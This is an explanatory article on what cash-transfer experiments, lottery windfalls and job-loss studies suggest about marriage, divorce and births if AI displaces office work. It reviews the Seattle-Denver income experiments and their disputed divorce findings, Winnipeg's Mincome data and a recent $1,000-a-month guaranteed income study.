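# What cash experiments, windfalls and layoffs suggest about family life if AI replaces office jobs

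## How money and work can affect a family

Economists and sociologists have studied since at least the 1930s how money and paid work affect whether people marry, stay married, have children and share the housework. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a large part of office work, many people could lose their jobs, and governments might replace some of the lost pay with cash. The two have not yet happened together on a large scale. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that no country has adopted a permanent universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Predictions about how this would affect family life therefore rely on studies of people who received money and kept their jobs, and of people who lost their jobs and got whatever benefits their country paid.

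The number of office workers who would lose their jobs is also uncertain. AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, does not by itself mean that an employer will cut the job.

### Why money and work need separate treatment

An unconditional cash transfer is money given with no requirement to work, to spend it in a given way or to have a child. It adds to a family's income without taking away anyone's job. Job displacement is the loss of a job because a workplace closes or cuts staff, not because of the worker's conduct. The worker loses a daily timetable, status and career prospects as well as income, and a government payment restores only the income.

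Psychologists have long disagreed about how much the non-financial benefits of work matter. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, traces the dispute to Marie Jahoda, who held that unemployment hurts mainly because people lose structure, social contact, status, activity and shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer thought the shortage of money caused most of the harm because it leaves people unable to plan. An Australian survey of unemployed people partly supported both views. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, but including status, time structure and purpose improved the prediction.

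One experiment separated the effect of work from the effect of money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. The first got a part-time surveying job for two months, the second got the same money without the job, and the third got only a small fee for answering questions. Compared with the third group, the job raised an index of psychosocial wellbeing by 0.21 units, while the cash raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Workers also came to feel more valuable to their families. A camp where formal work is illegal is very different from an insurance office, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other settings. Still, very few studies hold pay constant and vary only the work.

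In the American and Swedish lottery studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. The studies therefore provide evidence about how money affects families, but almost no evidence about life without a job.

### Six routes from money and work to the family

The table gives the direction in which each route pushes if nothing else changes.

| Route | Marriages | Divorces | Births |
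|---|---|---|---|
| Income effect of extra cash | More | Usually fewer | More |
| Independence effect of extra cash | Either way | More | Fewer, if couples part |
| Lower opportunity cost of time after a layoff | Little direct push | Little direct push | More |
| Smaller gains from specialising when the main earner loses a job | Fewer | More | Fewer, through marriage |
| Breadwinner norm when a husband loses his job | Fewer | More | Fewer, through marriage |
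| Greater uncertainty about the future | Later or fewer | More, through strain | Later or fewer |

The **income effect** is the change in behaviour that comes from having more or less money while wages and prices stay the same. Its direction is fairly well established for births and less certain for divorce. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues report in *The economics of fertility* that births usually rise when men's incomes rise for reasons outside the family's control. In *The Income Maintenance Experiments and the Issues of Marital Stability and Family Composition*, a review of American cash experiments, the economist Glen Cain found only weak support for the usual argument that money relieves the strain poverty puts on a marriage. Divorce and incomes both rose through the twentieth century, and the traits that help a person earn may also help a marriage last. Money can also pay for a divorce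 that a couple already wanted.

That last possibility is close to the **independence effect**, in which a partner who could afford to live alone finds it easier to leave a relationship. Cain preferred to treat it as a price, meaning how much a woman would receive apart from her husband compared with what she would receive if she stayed. A wife's own earnings make leaving affordable but also ease the household's money worries, so the two theories that *Whose money matters?* (2014) compares give opposite predictions for the same earnings.

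Making divorce easier can also encourage people to marry, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of married couples. Between 2001 and 2009, a loophole let Dutch couples divorce without a lawyer or a court, which often saved them several thousand euros. Divorce rates were about 10% higher than in the surrounding years. But Hubner and Kabatek (2026), in *Can looser ties sustain marriage?*, estimate that cheaper divorce led to more extra marriages than extra divorces, so the number of married couples rose. The rise in divorces is visible in the raw statistics. The net gain in marriages is less certain because it comes from a model of what would have happened without the loophole. The saving on legal fees was also a one-off, so the result may not apply to a monthly income.

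The **opportunity cost of time** is the pay and career progress a person gives up by spending time on children or the home. Doepke and colleagues show how it works with a small model in which each child takes up a fixed share φ of the mother's working time. Write H for the husband's full-time wage, W for the wife's, and δ for the weight the couple puts on having children. The number of children they choose is

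n = [δ / (1 + δ)] × (1 / φ) × (1 + H / W)

If the husband earns twice what his wife does, the last bracket equals 3. Cash is added to the husband's wage, so a transfer worth half her wage raises the bracket to 3.5 and births by a sixth. If his wage halves instead, the bracket falls to 2 and births fall by a third. If her wage halves, the bracket rises to 5 and births rise by two thirds, because she gives up less pay when she spends time on children. A layoff can therefore raise or lower births, depending on which spouse loses the job.

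The model is too simple for those magnitudes to be taken literally. It assigns all the childcare to the lower-paid spouse, which implies that a husband who lost his job would take over the care of the baby. Doepke and colleagues also stress that the trade-off has weakened in rich countries as nurseries and fathers have taken on more of the care. Unemployment also differs from a low wage. A jobless woman has time, but she may fear that a baby will end her chances of finding work again. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, cites research in which unemployment and unstable contracts lower births, which is hard to explain if the main force is that parents give up less in earnings to care for a child.

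The economist Gary Becker explained marriage through **specialisation**, the idea that two people produce more together if one concentrates on earning and the other on the home. In his model, a higher male wage raises that gain and a higher female wage shrinks it. *Fortunate Families?*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, points out that the model doesn't clearly predict any effect from cash with no work attached, since it changes neither wage. The model does predict an effect from a layoff, which removes what the earner was contributing. Critics doubt that specialising holds every couple together. *Income Dynamics in Couples* describes a comparison in which longer working hours for the woman went with more divorce among married couples but fewer break-ups among cohabiting ones.

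The **breadwinner norm** is the expectation that a husband should be the family's main earner. The idea goes back to interviews with unemployed men during the Depression, who lost authority at home as the months passed, and studies of earning and housework examine how strong the norm still is. Cash aid could even do harm under this norm. Bishop (1977), in *Jobs, Cash Transfers, and Marital Instability*, suggested that some families would see a cheque for low earners as a sign that the husband had failed, but would not see the same sum in his pay packet that way. Wolf and MacDonald (1978), in *The Earnings of Males and Marital Disruption*, distinguish between how much a man earns, how much his earnings vary, and how they compare with those of similar men. Earlier work that they review found more break-ups where husbands did either much worse or much better than expected.

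The last route is **uncertainty** about the future. The sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer argued that people put off marrying until a man's long-term prospects become clear. A permanent payment would remove some of that uncertainty, but one that stops after three years removes little. When an entire occupation disappears, everyone in it becomes less certain about the future, including those who still have jobs.

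Most real events set off several of these effects at once, so predicting the direction of the overall result requires data on their relative sizes as well as theory.

### One couple and $1,000 a month

Mark and Erin are an invented couple with a child. Mark takes home $4,000 a month and Erin $2,000. If they parted, the child would live with Erin, and she would need $2,600 a month to run her own home. This example leaves out child support. An extra $1,000 a month then becomes available.

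| Who receives the $1,000 | After a divorce | Income together | Erin alone | Mark alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Erin | Erin keeps it | $7,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Mark | Mark keeps it | $7,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Either one | They split it equally | $7,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| The couple | It stops | $7,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

If the money is Erin's to keep, she clears $2,600 and can afford to leave. If she was staying only because she could not afford the rent, the payment ends the marriage. If they mostly fought about bills, it may save the marriage. If Mark keeps the money, Erin has more reason to stay, because she is still $600 short on her own and the household she would be leaving is richer. A payment that stops at divorce gives both of them a reason to stay.

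Cesarini and colleagues use the division of wealth at divorce to distinguish between explanations for why a wife's windfall and a husband's windfall could affect divorce differently. If couples divided everything equally, each spouse would leave with the same amount whoever received the windfall, so any difference would have to come from changes to life inside the marriage, for instance through the breadwinner norm. Equal division is the default under Swedish law, but Swedish wealth records show that many couples end up far from an equal split.

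If Mark loses his job and receives the $1,000 as partial replacement for his wages, the couple has $3,000 together. Erin alone would have $2,000 and one fewer person to feed, so in money terms the marriage now offers her very little. If Erin loses her job instead and receives the same $1,000, she is $1,600 short of affording a home of her own and less able to leave than she was before any payment.

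The form of the payment also matters. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) distinguishes a universal basic income, which goes to both employed and displaced workers, from severance pay and wage insurance, which go only to displaced workers. A universal payment of $1,000 per adult would put Erin above her $2,600 even if both of them kept their jobs.

### How the studies identify causes

Simply comparing employed and unemployed husbands will be misleading about how unemployment affects marriage. Bishop gives the example of a violent temper, which can lead to a man losing both his job and his marriage. Finding him work would not repair the marriage. Researchers have four main ways to avoid this problem.

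The cleanest method is random assignment. Researchers choose at random which families get cash. With enough families, the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits such as temper, so a later difference between them comes from the cash. The first large American trials tested a negative income tax (NIT), a guaranteed minimum income that the government withdraws gradually as the family earns more. These trials were limited in size and length. The families knew that the payments would last only three to five years, some dropped out, and a few hundred families receiving payments cannot change a whole town's attitudes toward divorce.

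Lotteries assign money at random at no cost to researchers, and the sums are far larger than in cash experiments. Cesarini and colleagues compare, for example, Swedes who held the same number of tickets in the same draw, where luck alone decided who won. The results may not carry over to a national payment, because a single man who wins also moves up relative to other single men. If he marries because of that higher rank, paying everybody would change neither the ranking nor the number of weddings. If he marries because he has reached some absolute level of security, paying everybody would lead to more weddings.

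When a plant closes, calm and violent workers alike lose their jobs, so a worker's character does not explain the job loss. Studies of plant closures come closest to showing what an AI layoff would do. However, they measure the combined effect of losing the pay and losing the job, so they cannot show how much each contributes to divorce.

The fourth design, regional shocks, compares places where demand for workers fell with places where it held up. Unlike the other three, it captures effects on the marriage market, the pool of possible partners in a place. A woman whose own job is safe may still find fewer men nearby with steady pay. But a declining town changes in many ways at once, and some people leave, so the effect of lower demand for workers is harder to isolate.

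All four produce estimates with a margin of error, which researchers usually report as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Among married Swedish women, a prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) raised the chance of divorce within five years by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error also of 2.3. (A rise from 10% to 12% is 2 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms.) The interval therefore stretches from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of nearly 7, so "no significant effect" here means that the result is inconclusive.

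### Postponed births, forgone births and baby bonuses

A couple who planned a second child for 2030 may have it in 2033 or never have it, and for the first few years the data look the same in both cases. Timing also affects short cash experiments. Cain explained that couples may have a child they would have had anyway sooner, while the payments last, which exaggerates the effect on births. These experiments can also understate the effect, because three years of money is a weak incentive to take on a dependant for 16 to 20 years.

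Researchers can tell whether births were postponed or forgone by following women until their childbearing years are nearly over. Doepke and colleagues cite work by Janet Currie and Hannes Schwandt that tracks American women who experienced high unemployment in their state as young adults. These women did not make up the missing births later. The shortfall grew as they aged, mostly because more of them stayed childless.

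Baby bonuses don't show how income alone affects births. A parent gets the bonus only by having a child, so it lowers the cost of the child as well as raising income, and a rise in births could come entirely from the lower cost. For a similar reason, Cesarini and colleagues leave out policies that change much besides income when they compare their results with other research. A negative income tax can also mix the two effects, because the guaranteed payment can grow with the size of the family, so a third child brings in extra money.

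## The negative income tax experiments and the dispute over divorce

Between 1968 and the mid-1970s, American and Canadian governments started five experiments with a negative income tax. Officials mainly wanted to know how much less people would work if the state guaranteed them an income. But a finding about divorce did the most political damage, and researchers have disagreed about it ever since.

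The first experiment began in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1968 and enrolled 1,357 two-parent families. Researchers then ran trials in rural Iowa and North Carolina and in Gary, Indiana. The largest experiment began in Seattle in 1970 and in Denver a year later. Manitoba's experiment, Mincome, ran from 1974 to 1978. It included a randomised trial in Winnipeg and a town where every low-income family could enrol.

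Most of these trials produced little evidence about marriage at the time. Cain reports that only about 2% of couples in the rural trial broke up, with or without payments, and that the Gary trial found no effect on break-ups. The New Jersey results looked inconclusive until the Seattle-Denver researchers reanalysed them and found more break-ups among the paid families. The Manitoba trial ran out of research money and, according to Riddell and Riddell (2025) in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, closed without a final report and with most of its records still on paper. For decades, the argument therefore relied on the results from Seattle and Denver.

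### What the Seattle and Denver families received

About 4,800 families on low to middle incomes enrolled in the experiment, including 2,770 couples. SRI International, a research institute, designed it and analysed the results. A family of four with no other income received $3,800, $4,800 or $5,600 a year in 1971 dollars, depending on its plan. The median American family income in 1971 was $10,300.

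The experiment withdrew 50, 70 or 80 cents of a family's payment for each dollar the family earned. There were eleven plans in all, and in some of them the withdrawal rate fell as earnings rose. If a family with a $4,800 guarantee and a 50% withdrawal rate earned $4,000, it would lose $2,000 of its payment and end up with $6,800. Its payments would stop once it earned $9,600.

If a couple separated, the wife and children kept a guarantee of their own, which for a mother with two children was $3,200, $4,200 or $5,000 a year, depending on the plan. Control families could apply for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American welfare programme of the time. AFDC paid about $3,200 a year to a mother of two with no earnings and, with few exceptions, nothing to a couple living together. The lowest plan therefore gave a separated mother roughly what she could already get from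 welfare, and the other two gave her more.

Of the couples who joined a treatment group at the start, 69% had a three-year plan and 31% a five-year plan. Researchers later moved a small number onto another plan, which they promised would last 20 years.

The experiment also tested a training programme, which offered job counselling and, to some families, subsidies for courses. Among couples with children, 473 could get only cash, 544 only training and 870 both, while 547 were controls. About as many wives as husbands used the training. The training could itself have led to divorce if it raised wives' earning power and so made it easier for them to leave.

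To keep costs down, the researchers put fewer of the poorest families on the most generous plans. Assignment was random only among families of the same race, city, family type and income band, so a sound comparison has to be between families in the same group.

### More break-ups, especially at the lowest guarantee

Three sociologists, Lyle Groeneveld, Nancy Tuma and Michael Hannan, analysed the effects on marriage. They counted a couple as broken up if the partners had lived apart for at least 30 days and one of them confirmed the separation. In their first article, which appeared in 1977 and covered two years, they put the increase in break-ups under the $3,800 guarantee at 63% for Black couples, 83% for Hispanic couples and 194% for white couples.

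The estimates shrank as more data came in, but the team's final report in 1983 still described a dramatic rise in breakups. *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) sets out the report's main results. The table shows how much more often couples eligible for cash broke up than control couples over the first three years.

| Plan | White couples | Black couples | Hispanic couples |
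|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year, all guarantees | +53% | +57% | +1% |
| Three-year, all guarantees | +10% | +16% | +1% |
| Five-year, $3,800 guarantee | +82% | +60% | +30% |
| Five-year, $5,600 guarantee | +14% | +20% | −34% |

Break-ups were common even without payments. Over three years, 16% of white couples, 24% of Black couples and 20% of Hispanic couples in the control group separated. For white couples that is about 5.6% a year, so a 53% increase would raise the rate to about 8.6%, or about three extra break-ups a year for every 100 couples.

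The bottom two rows of the table are hard to explain because the estimated rise in marital breakups was largest under the $3,800 guarantee, where a wife gained least by leaving. Economists expected that plan to protect marriages, since it paid the couple if they stayed together and gave a separated wife no more than AFDC already offered. They were less sure about the $5,600 guarantee, which paid a separated wife far more than welfare did.

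Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan offered two explanations. One was that a small payment was enough to make the wife feel independent but did little to ease the couple's money worries, whereas a large payment eased those worries enough to offset the independence effect. The other was that a dollar from the experiment was worth more to her than a dollar of AFDC, because she already knew about the money, did not have to apply and wait for it, and faced less stigma for taking it.

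Cain and Wissoker doubted the second explanation. They argued that a mother who wanted to leave was unlikely to stay for years to avoid filling in an application form, so easier access might bring a separation forward by weeks or months without causing it. They also had no direct evidence on stigma. Many families already on AFDC refused to switch to the experiment's payments, even when these were higher, because they feared losing medical cover or housing subsidies.

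Politicians used the Seattle-Denver findings before researchers had settled the dispute over them. In 1978 President Carter's administration was proposing cash and jobs for poor two-parent families, partly because it argued that AFDC encouraged fathers to leave. Opponents cited the Seattle-Denver figures in response. Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, quote Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan telling a hearing that the country could accept a small fall in working hours, but that "breaking up families is a large event". The political scientist Gilbert Steiner later concluded that the evidence had persuaded key politicians that an affordable guaranteed income would weaken families. Critics of welfare such as Charles Murray and George Gilder used the evidence through the 1980s.

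### Cain and Wissoker's reanalysis

Cain and Wissoker give the fullest account of the reanalysis in *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (1988). They first reproduced the original team's finding that couples who could get cash had 20% more break-ups, averaged over all three ethnic groups and both plan lengths. The famous "40 to 60 percent" figure described only white and Black couples on five-year plans, who made up a quarter of the couples eligible for cash.

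They then dropped childless couples, who could not have claimed AFDC, added the later years of the experiment and separated the effects of cash and training. Compared with control couples, the break-up rate was 14% higher with cash alone, 12% higher with training alone and 38% higher with both. The cash-only result was not statistically significant, and it varied by group, with a rise of about 30% for Black couples and a fall of about 20% for Hispanic couples, neither of them significant.

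Looking at cash alone is the cleanest way to study a cash policy, but it leaves out nearly two thirds of the couples who were eligible for money. It is also unclear whether combining cash with training had any effect beyond their separate effects. If those separate effects multiplied, a couple eligible for both would have a break-up rate about 28% higher (1.14 × 1.12). With samples this small, the observed 38% is not far from that. The original team had assumed separate effects, which looks more defensible than Cain and Wissoker allowed.

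Couples who dropped out could also distort the comparison. About 20% of control couples left the study early, against 12% in the treatment groups. Wives receiving payments had a good reason to keep answering interviews after a separation, which usually raised their payments. Control wives had no such reason, so the researchers probably missed more break-ups among the controls.

Nobody knows what happened to the couples who dropped out of the experiment, so any correction for them is a guess. Cain and Wissoker assumed that control couples who dropped out broke up 25% more often than those who stayed, and that couples eligible for cash who dropped out broke up half as often. Under these assumptions, the cash-only increase in breakups fell from 14% to 5%. Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan accepted corrections of similar size, about 10% for Black couples and 5% for white couples.

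They disagreed more about **timing**. Temporary payments can bring forward a divorce that would have happened anyway, just as they can bring forward a birth. Cain uses a small example to show how this distorts the break-up rate, which is the number of break-ups divided by the total years couples spent together during the study. Suppose researchers follow four couples for three years and two of them part. If both part in the first year, the rate is 2 out of 8 couple-years, or 25%. If both part in the third, it is 2 out of 12, or 17%, even though the same number of marriages ended.

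Cain and Wissoker therefore let the breakup rate change over time. It fell by about 3% a year among control couples, but by 14% a year among cash-only couples. In their model, the number of cash-only couples who had broken up was 17% above the control group after three years, 5% above it after five and 3% below it after seven. The welfare critic Martin Anderson supported the original finding with figures that show a similar pattern. He cited a 430% increase among white couples on the lowest guarantee in the first six months, but 244% over two years.

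The timing argument is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. The difference in trends between the groups was significant only at the 13% level, which most researchers would treat as weak evidence. Only 30% of couples were in the experiment for five years, and 6% for seven.

Cain and Wissoker also found that of 624 wives who separated and stayed in the study, 184 went back to their husbands. Separated wives in the cash-only group reconciled at a rate 20% to 27% higher than separated control wives. Some of those separations may not have been serious. Families receiving payments reported their marital status every month and control families every four months, so the researchers were more likely to hear about a short separation in a paid family. A few families also lied about separating to get more money.

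Cain and Wissoker concluded that cash had no effect of any practical size on break-ups, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence allows. Cain had earlier estimated that white couples who received only cash broke up at a 17% higher rate, with a margin of error running from about 20% lower to about 70% higher. They did show that the 40% to 60% claim was a poor guide to what a permanent cash programme would do, but not that such a programme would be harmless. They also left the puzzle about generosity unsolved, since in their analysis too, couples were less likely to break up the more money the wife could expect after leaving.

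Hannan and Tuma replied in 1990, when Cain and Wissoker's work appeared in a journal, but the two sides did not reach agreement. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, still cite the exchange as a disagreement over how robust the result is. The original team had already considered several of the objections in its 1983 report. It tested the effect of dropouts by assuming that they broke up two to ten times as often as couples who stayed in the experiment, found no significant changes over time, and judged fraud too rare to matter. Michael Keeley used a different method in 1987 and also found a sizeable rise in divorce.

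The two teams disagreed partly over which question to answer. Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan measured what happened to couples in the first three years of a particular package of cash and training, and found that more of them separated than in the control group. Cain and Wissoker wanted to know how a permanent cash program would affect families with children, compared with AFDC. But both teams assumed that the families receiving payments were similar to the controls at the start.

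### The problem with Seattle

A balance test checks that assumption by comparing the groups before any payments begin. If assignment was random, the differences should be no bigger than chance would produce. Riddell and Riddell ran these tests for two-parent families in every experiment except the rural one, and Seattle and Gary failed.

Before the experiment in Seattle, men in the treatment group had been earning $159 a month less than control men, and the sample average was $392. Their wives had been earning $47 less than control wives, and the average was $86. Treated families were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be on welfare, in a sample where only 9% were. In Gary, by contrast, treated men were more likely than control men to have a job, and treated women were less likely than control women to be on welfare. Price and Song also found lower prior earnings among treated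 people in Seattle, but the gap was only about a tenth of average earnings in their sample, which included single parents.

The likely cause in Seattle was a slump at Boeing, the city's dominant employer. All the control families entered the experiment in December 1970, but the treatment families entered between October 1970 and October 1971. Half of them entered in the last three months of that period, after unemployment in Seattle had reached 14% in the spring and summer of 1971. Gary's steel industry also began to collapse during enrolment, in June 1971. Price and Song suggest another possible cause. Seven percent of the eligible families whom the researchers located refused to enrol, and nobody recorded which groups they would have joined.

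Many of the treated families in Seattle joined soon after the worst months of a severe recession, while all the control families joined before those months. If layoffs strain marriages, more treated couples than control couples would have separated even without payments. Adjusting for past income does not fully solve this, because a family in which the husband has just lost his job can have the same usual income as one in which he has not. The Seattle payments may still have broken up some marriages, but researchers cannot use these data to separate that effect from the recession's.

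Riddell and Riddell then estimated break-ups for each place on its own, counting any separation during the experiment.

| Place | Control couples who separated | Effect of being offered payments | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 21.2% | +6.8 points | +1.7 to +11.9 |
| Denver | 27.4% | +1.5 points | −3.4 to +6.4 |
| Winnipeg | 24.6% | −1.6 points | −6.7 to +3.5 |

They conclude that Seattle alone produced the rise in divorce, which goes a little too far. The Denver estimate is small, but its interval includes an increase almost as large as Seattle's, and the difference between the two cities could be due to chance. Cain had also split his results by city. Among Black couples in Denver, the 44 on the five-year cash-only plan broke up at more than twice the control rate, as did the 96 offered three years of cash and training. With so many small groups, a few striking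 results are likely by chance. Cain also compared these couples with controls from both cities together, which could exaggerate an effect in Denver, where couples separated more often anyway.

The results from sites with sound random assignment therefore provide no good evidence that cash breaks up marriages. They make an increase in breakups as large as 40% to 60% very unlikely for couples as a whole, but are consistent with a moderate rise or fall.

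### Less paid work and happier wives in Winnipeg

Riddell and Riddell also overturned the conclusion, long reported in reviews of the experiments, that people barely cut their work. Their estimates of the fall in hours are much larger than the standard figures for Manitoba, which were 1% for men and 3% for women.

| Place | Women's hours | Women with a job | Men's hours | Men with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
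| Winnipeg | −26% | −17% | −8% | −5% |
| Denver | −21% | −22% | −10% | −6% |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −36% | −32% | −2% | 0% |

All of these falls are statistically significant except those for men in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, although the fall in Winnipeg men's employment is only just significant.

The changes come mainly from better data. The original New Jersey analysis used only the 693 families who stayed married throughout and missed few interviews. The earlier Manitoba study grouped childless single men with husbands, and its sample does not match the surviving records. Riddell and Riddell went to the archives in Winnipeg and copied out the paper files, which raised the number of couples by 65%, to 821.

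The percentages for women look large partly because few wives in these families had jobs to begin with. In New Jersey only 15% of wives in the control group worked, so a 32% fall means about five fewer working wives in every 100.

The Winnipeg files also contained a questionnaire that nobody had fully analysed. Husbands and wives answered it when they enrolled and again about two years later. The treatment and control groups gave similar answers at enrolment. In the second round, 75% of wives in the control group said they were happy with their marriage. The offer of payments raised the share of wives who said this by 12 percentage points. For husbands the rise was 7 points, from a higher starting level.

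The share of wives satisfied with their husband's help around the house rose 16 points, from 57%, and the share who agreed with him about housework rose 12 points, from 44%. These effects were smaller and less certain among husbands. Women also went to church more often, which Riddell and Riddell use as a sign of a fuller social life.

Much of the gap seems to come from a decline among the controls. At enrolment, 87% of control wives were happy with their marriage and 69% were satisfied with their husband's help, and both figures were much lower two years later. The money may have done more to prevent a decline than to improve marriages, although fewer couples answered the second time, so the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same people.

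The questionnaire asked about satisfaction and agreement but not about hours spent cooking or cleaning, so husbands on the payments may have done no more housework than before. Wives had cut their paid hours by about a quarter, and may have minded the housework less because they had more time.

Wives who said at enrolment that they were happy with their marriage were 7 percentage points less likely to separate during the experiment. Riddell and Riddell suggest that payments might therefore make marriages more stable in the long run. This is speculation, since separations in Winnipeg did not clearly fall while the payments lasted.

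### Births, remarriage and the next forty years

We can learn little about births from the experiments, which researchers designed to study work. Price and Song, summarising the original research, report few consistent effects on fertility.

Evidence on new marriages is just as limited. Of the 624 separated wives in Seattle and Denver, 83 married someone else, too few to compare eleven payment plans. The rules also allowed payments to the new partner if a grown son or daughter in a paid family married or moved in with someone. Cain likened this to a dowry that nobody else in the local marriage market could offer and that no national programme was likely to copy.

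He thought welfare's bigger effect was probably on whether single mothers married at all, since AFDC usually stopped if they did. If a negative income tax encouraged more of them to marry, and those marriages were fragile, divorces could rise even as more children grew up with both parents. An experiment that follows existing couples cannot measure an effect on new marriages.

Price and Song followed the Seattle and Denver families for four decades. The surviving files had no names, so they matched families to government records by the pattern of the children's birthdays, which limited them to families with at least two children. They found 45% of the parents and 59% of the children.

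In the decades after the payments ended, parents in the treatment group earned an average of $1,800 a year less than control parents (in 2013 dollars), a gap of about 7%. Most of the gap appeared between ages 50 and 60. For each extra dollar of government benefits, lifetime earnings fell by about three dollars. Treated parents were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them. Price and Song think the payments may have led people to retire earlier, perhaps because they had saved some of the money, but they could not establish the reason. The results in Denver alone were similar but less precise.

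Their children turned out much like the children of control families. Price and Song found no significant effect on any of their main measures, and their data rule out a change of more than about $1,500 a year in the children's adult earnings. For marriage and divorce, they had only Washington State records. These records miss anyone who moved away, and they cover the Seattle families, for whom the original comparison was already unreliable.

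## A thousand dollars a month for three years in Texas and Illinois

Between November 2020 and October 2023, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month. They gave another 2,000 people $50 a month as a control group. OpenResearch ran the study with academics from four universities, who have published separate papers on work, children and relationships.

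This payment isolates the effect of money better than the negative income tax did. It did not shrink as recipients earned more, or change if they married, separated or had a child. It went into the recipient's own bank account, so anyone who left a partner kept all of it. If cash breaks up couples by making it affordable to live alone, this payment had a good chance of breaking them up.

### Who took part and who paid

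*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) describes the study's design. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Their average household income before the study was about $29,900 a year, and the payments raised that by 40%. At the start, 58% had a job, 57% lived with children, 33% lived with a partner and 22% were married. About two thirds were women, and a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

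Most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month and did not know they might get $1,000. The organisers sent about 1.1 million letters and got fewer than 39,000 replies. Those who enrolled still resembled the eligible population fairly closely, with slightly more women, renters and graduates.

The random assignment was much sounder than in Seattle. Everyone received $50 a month during enrolment, which gave the least committed people time to drop out before the researchers assigned the groups. They accepted only a random draw that left the two groups similar on a long list of traits. At the start, 22.1% of recipients and 22.2% of controls were married. About 96% of participants answered the last main interview, and response rates in the two groups differed by about 3 percentage points.

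OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Grants from American public research agencies helped to pay for the research. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman promoted the project because he thought some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaces people in jobs. The experiment gave people cash but did not take away anyone's job, so it tests only the cash half of Altman's scenario.

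Interviewers enrolled people in person until March 2020 and then by telephone, and the first year of payments overlapped with the disruption from COVID-19. Both groups lived through the pandemic, so it alone cannot explain a difference between them, but it could have changed what people did with extra money. Vivalt and colleagues therefore gave most weight to data from 2022 and 2023.

By then, pay for low-wage workers was rising fast. In the later surveys, control participants reported household incomes averaging about $48,000, far more than at the start. The experiment therefore shows what cash did when people could find work fairly easily, which is nearly the opposite of conditions during a wave of layoffs.

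### Little sign of a change in marriage or divorce

*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, August 2026), the team's paper on households, found no effect on its overall measures of household stability. The employment paper gives more detail on marriage and break-ups. The first three rows of the table come from figures rounded to whole percentage points, so their intervals are rough.

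| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the $1,000 payment | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced | 10% | −1 point | −3 to +1 |
| Has a spouse | 28% | −1 point | −3 to +1 |
| In a romantic relationship | 58% | +1 point | −1 to +3 |
| Participant ended a relationship | 7.8% | +2.3 points | +0.7 to +3.9 |
| Partner ended a relationship | 3.7% | +0.5 points | −0.5 to +1.5 |

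The fourth row looks like the independence effect, since recipients were more likely to report ending a relationship themselves. Recipients also started or ended relationships slightly more often. But Vivalt and colleagues found that any extra turnover involved partners who lived elsewhere. The usual argument, that cash helps people afford rent after a breakup, does not apply to couples who already live apart.

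The result may also be due to chance. The researchers tested a very large number of outcomes, and about five in every 100 tests will look significant at the usual threshold even if the money changed nothing. When they corrected for the number of tests, neither the extra break-ups nor the extra turnover remained significant.

Only about 330 recipients and 650 controls, out of 3,000 participants, lived with a partner at the start, so the study could have missed a change of several percentage points in the separation rate. If 20% of the control couples separated over three years, roughly the rate in Seattle and Denver, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 5 points either way. Even an estimate of exactly zero would then be compatible with separations rising from 20% to 25% or falling to 15%.

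A sample of this size would probably have revealed the 40% to 60% increase that critics of welfare took from the Seattle-Denver reports, since that would mean 8 to 12 more separations per 100 couples. It would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting the 6.8-point increase that Riddell and Riddell estimated for Seattle. It would usually have missed an increase of 2 or 3 points, though that would still affect many families if a whole country received the payment.

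The divorce figures are similarly imprecise. The top of the interval is about one extra divorced person per 100 participants, but only 22 in 100 were married at the start, so that would mean between four and five extra divorces per 100 married participants. Some couples who separated may also not have finished divorcing by the last interview.

The result for marriage is more informative, because the interval excludes a rise of more than a point or two in the share of recipients with a spouse. This is evidence against a large, quick effect of income on marriage, at least when people know the payments will end. The study didn't test what would happen if possible partners were also better off, because the recipients were scattered over 19 counties and most of the people they might have married got nothing.

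"Household stability" also covers more than marriage. The team's analysis plan, *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”* by Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues, puts it in a separate group of outcomes from relationship status. Each group combines several measures into an index, so a rise in one measure can cancel a fall in another. Finding no effect on the index is therefore weaker evidence than finding no effect on every measure within it.

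### The result on trust that changed direction

Rhodes and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that recipients with partners had better relationships with them and trusted them more. This would fit the argument that money relieves strain at home and support the Winnipeg finding that payments made more wives happy with their marriages.

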